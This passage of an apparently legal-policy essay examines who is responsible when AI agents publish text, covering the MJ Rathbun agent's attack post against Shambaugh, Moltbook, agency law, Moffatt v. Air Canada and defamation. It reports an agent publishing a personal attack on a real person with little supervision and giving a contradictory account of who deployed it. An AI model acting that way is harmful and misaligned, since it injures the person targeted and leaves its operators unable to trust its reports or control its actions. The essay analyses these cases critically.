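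The SOUL.md file that the operator published included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", which could help explain the attack. But the operator didn't know when those lines had appeared, so either the operator or the agent may have added them. The agent's own account doesn't settle the question, because in one comment it both mentioned guidance from its operator and claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh sensibly gave the comment little weight.

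He also thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the person attacked. But if the operator ordered the post, the attack was the operator's own and the program ghostwrote it, whereas if the operator didn't order it, the complaint against them is carelessness.

Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which published AI-invented quotations attributed to him when it covered the story. The site admitted the mistake and its reporter took responsibility, so readers knew who was to blame.

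### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Agents there appeared to debate their own consciousness and start a religion about crustaceans, and screenshots spread widely. Meta bought the site in March, according to Fortune (2026).

Much less of the activity on Moltbook was independent than it looked. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz got into its unprotected database within days of the site's launch. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. People could post as agents with a simple command, and Moltbook had no way to detect this. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged some of the most popular posts, including one that seemed to call on agents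 to invent a secret language.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts and treated them all as the work of AI, which is a risky assumption given what Wiz found.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents from the people by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a schedule, such as every four hours, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. For the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a coefficient of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

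| Coefficient | Share of accounts | Li's interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 15.3% | The agent posted on its own schedule | A person chose the message and had the agent post it on schedule |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 29.9% | Unclear | |
| Above 1.0 | 54.8% | A person influenced the posting | The agent was answering mentions, retrying after an error or running on a laptop that someone kept closing |

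Li traced six viral themes, such as the crustacean religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. In one of them, agents wrote about "my human". That phrase came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. The idea for a post can therefore come from the website rather than the operator or the agent.

The method needs independent confirmation, but the paper's main attempt to provide it is contradictory. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that accounts under human influence returned first, but later attributes a burst of regular posting to scheduled agents returning before people did. The timing categories also had no significant relationship with the accounts' promotional content or their owners' characteristics.

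*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove a person was involved. It describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each more than 700 characters long, arrived less than a millisecond apart, so nobody was typing them. Yet Moltbook once suspended the account for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI.

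Even in this case, the owner's influence is hard to rule out. eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about how agents could trust each other, and its regular job was building a security tool for its owner. The owner may have suggested the subject, or the agent may have picked it up from its work. The timing of posts can show that nobody was at the keyboard, but not what the owner had asked for beforehand.

Shambaugh cited Li as finding that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity. But the figure is a share of the accounts Li could classify, and it includes agents that wrote their own text after a person prompted them. An operator who says "post something now" has decided less than one who dictates the post, but either could make an account's posting times irregular.

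### Have agents filed public comments unprompted?

There appears to be no documented case of an agent commenting on a proposed rule without being asked to. Schmitz and colleagues' survey of government services found that people submitted most AI-written material by hand. The closest case is a comment to NIST signed by an "autonomous AI agent," but it included a line requiring its creator's approval.

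This is weak evidence that it has never happened. If the resident's agent filed a comment in her name, it would look like any other comment in the docket, and only she could say she hadn't asked for it. MJ Rathbun opened code requests, answered replies and published a blog with little supervision, and filling in a comment form is no harder.

### Software as its user's instrument

The Administrative Procedure Act lets "interested persons" comment. In the National Archives text, its definition of a person "includes" individuals, partnerships, companies and other organisations, but not agencies. The word "includes" leaves some room for additions, but everything listed is a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The EPA therefore has to give the resident a chance to comment, and she can use software to do so, but it doesn't have to give an agent that chance. The definition doesn't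 specify how much of the comment she must have decided.

A company could offer a way around this. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* discusses law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal for a limited liability company that has no members and is controlled by a computer program. A company counts as a person, so the program might be able to comment through it. Whether this works depends on each state's company law, which legislators can change.

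The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, starts from the same position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary that courts often follow, treats a program as an instrumentality of the person who uses it, so a program can be neither a legal agent nor a principal, the person an agent acts for. Powell notes that the *Restatement* limits this to programs "at present", and he argues that autonomous systems should now count as persons. The *Restatement*'s notes also mention a case in which dogs were the instrument of an armed robbery. A dog is a better comparison for an AI agent than a hammer is, because a dog can harm someone without its owner directing it to.

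One practical reason not to hold the agent responsible is that it can't pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out. Scholars disagree about how useful the rules for human agents are when applied to AI. Kolt (2026) uses them to identify problems such as disloyalty and excessive discretion, but warns that monitoring and penalties may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat the rules as a list of harms for engineers to prevent instead of applying them directly. Engineers would do this partly through the interfaces that control what an agent can do on other people's systems. Regulations.gov could follow this approach by accepting comments from agents only through a channel that records who is responsible for each one.

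Contract law already deals with software that acts unattended. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which calls such software an "electronic agent" and lets it form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. The law attributes the software's acts to the person using it. If the resident sets a program to reorder wood pellets and it does so, she generally can't refuse to pay just because she never saw the order. But she can owe money for pellets without having any opinion about them, so the rule is a poor guide to whether she agrees with a comment an agent posts for her.

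*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied a similar idea to a company's words. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him he could apply after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the discount and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

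The decision does not bind American courts, and the speech was easier to attribute than in the matplotlib case. Moffatt knew whose website he was using and reasonably took the chatbot's answer as the airline's. MJ Rathbun had its own name, account and blog, and readers did not know who was running it.

Several states have passed laws to prevent arguments like Air Canada's from succeeding. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny legal personhood to AI, in statutes that also cover animals or features of the environment. California's SB 1159 will exclude AI from the definition of a person for public participation. Under these laws, an agent cannot hold rights or duties, but the laws do not identify which human, if any, made the statement.

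### Approval afterwards

An operator who did not read a text before it was posted can still approve it afterwards, which is called ratification in agency law. A person who learns the important facts about an unauthorised act and accepts it becomes bound as if they had authorised it from the start. Strictly, the doctrine applies to acts by someone who could be a legal agent, so courts could extend it to software only by analogy.

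Ratification would suit public comments well. If the resident's agent files an objection in the morning, and she reads it that evening and tells the EPA that it states her view, the agency has no good reason to treat it differently from a comment she approved before filing. But she could also let the agent file fifty comments and endorse only the ones that were well received. The *Restatement* doesn't prevent this, because its rule against accepting the convenient part of an act and rejecting the rest applies only within a single act. An agency could deal with this by requiring confirmation before the comment period closes.

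Silence is harder to interpret. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of the reaction to the attack, told the agent "you should act more professional", and kept it running for six days. That sounds more like mild disapproval than acceptance. Still, someone who knows about a post and leaves it up when they could remove it is in a worse position than someone who has never heard of it.

### Defamation without a reader

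Defamation law is also hard to apply when an operator runs an agent without knowing what it wrote. An American plaintiff must usually prove fault as well as falsehood. A private person generally must show at least that the publisher was careless about the truth. A public figure, like the radio host who sued OpenAI, must prove actual malice, which depends on what the publisher knew or suspected. An operator who never saw the text had no belief about whether it was true, so actual malice would be almost impossible to prove.

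Carelessness is easier to argue, but the court would have to look for it earlier than usual. Courts normally ask whether the publisher should have checked a particular claim. Here the court would ask whether a reasonable person would let an agent with instructions such as "Don't stand down" publish posts about real people without review. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour a similar approach. They describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would judge the people who use them by whether they took reasonable care.

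Once somebody complains about a post, the operator could become liable for leaving it up. A property owner who knows about defamatory graffiti on a wall and unreasonably leaves it there can be liable for it, and a court could treat a blog the same way. No court appears to have ruled on the post about Shambaugh. He calls it defamatory, but part of it may be opinion, which the law generally protects.

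### Three possible answers

One answer is that the operator is always the speaker. This fits the idea of software as an instrument, and it gives people like Shambaugh somebody to hold responsible. *Janus* would probably support it too when the operator could have reviewed every post and chose not to. But it attributes opinions to people who don't hold them. If the resident's agent objected to the stove grants, the EPA would record her as an opponent of a programme she wanted. The rule could also help an organiser who sets an agent to write about every federal proposal, by giving them a citizen's full free speech claim to thousands of comments they have never read.

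A second answer is that nobody speaks, though the audience may still have a listener's right to read the text. This fits the case at the bottom of the table fairly well, where the owner asked for help with bills and the agent commented on a rule. But applied generally, it would reward people for not checking what their agents write. MJ Rathbun's operator would benefit from having said "dont ask me", and a lobbying firm could give a hundred agents a goal and disown whatever they wrote. The listener's right also doesn't help anyone the text has harmed.

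These answers seem opposed mainly because they use "speaking" to mean two things: being responsible for a message and agreeing with it. An operator can be liable for harm her agent causes without agreeing with what it wrote, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite she didn't want. The EPA could decline to count the agent's public comment as the resident's opinion until she confirmed it, and still hold her responsible, if Congress gave it that power, for false evidence the agent submitted because she was careless.

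The third answer is to make agents a labelled category of their own. An agency could post their comments separately and consider any facts or calculations in them, without counting the agents among the people who supported or opposed a rule. MJ Rathbun was openly an agent, so its case offers some evidence on how a label works. Shambaugh wrote that knowing this reassured him that the post did not come from an obsessive human who might hurt him. The post still persuaded people, and he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

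Labels are unreliable because people can lie about them in both directions. An organiser can leave the label off, as with any disclosure rule. People have also claimed to be agents on Moltbook to get attention, and someone who wants to defame a rival could write the attack by hand and blame a bot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how weak verification on the site made impersonation easy to scale and left identities ambiguous. A label also doesn't distinguish an agent that sends a letter its owner has read from one that picked the subject itself.

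A label would be more useful if it were tied to a person who could answer for the agent. Shambaugh calls for rules that let people trace an agent to its owner and hold the operator liable. An agency could keep the name confidential to protect a resident who has reasons to stay anonymous, and email her to ask whether the comment was her own view. If she said no or didn't reply, the comment could stay in the docket as an agent's work, and the EPA could still check its arithmetic.
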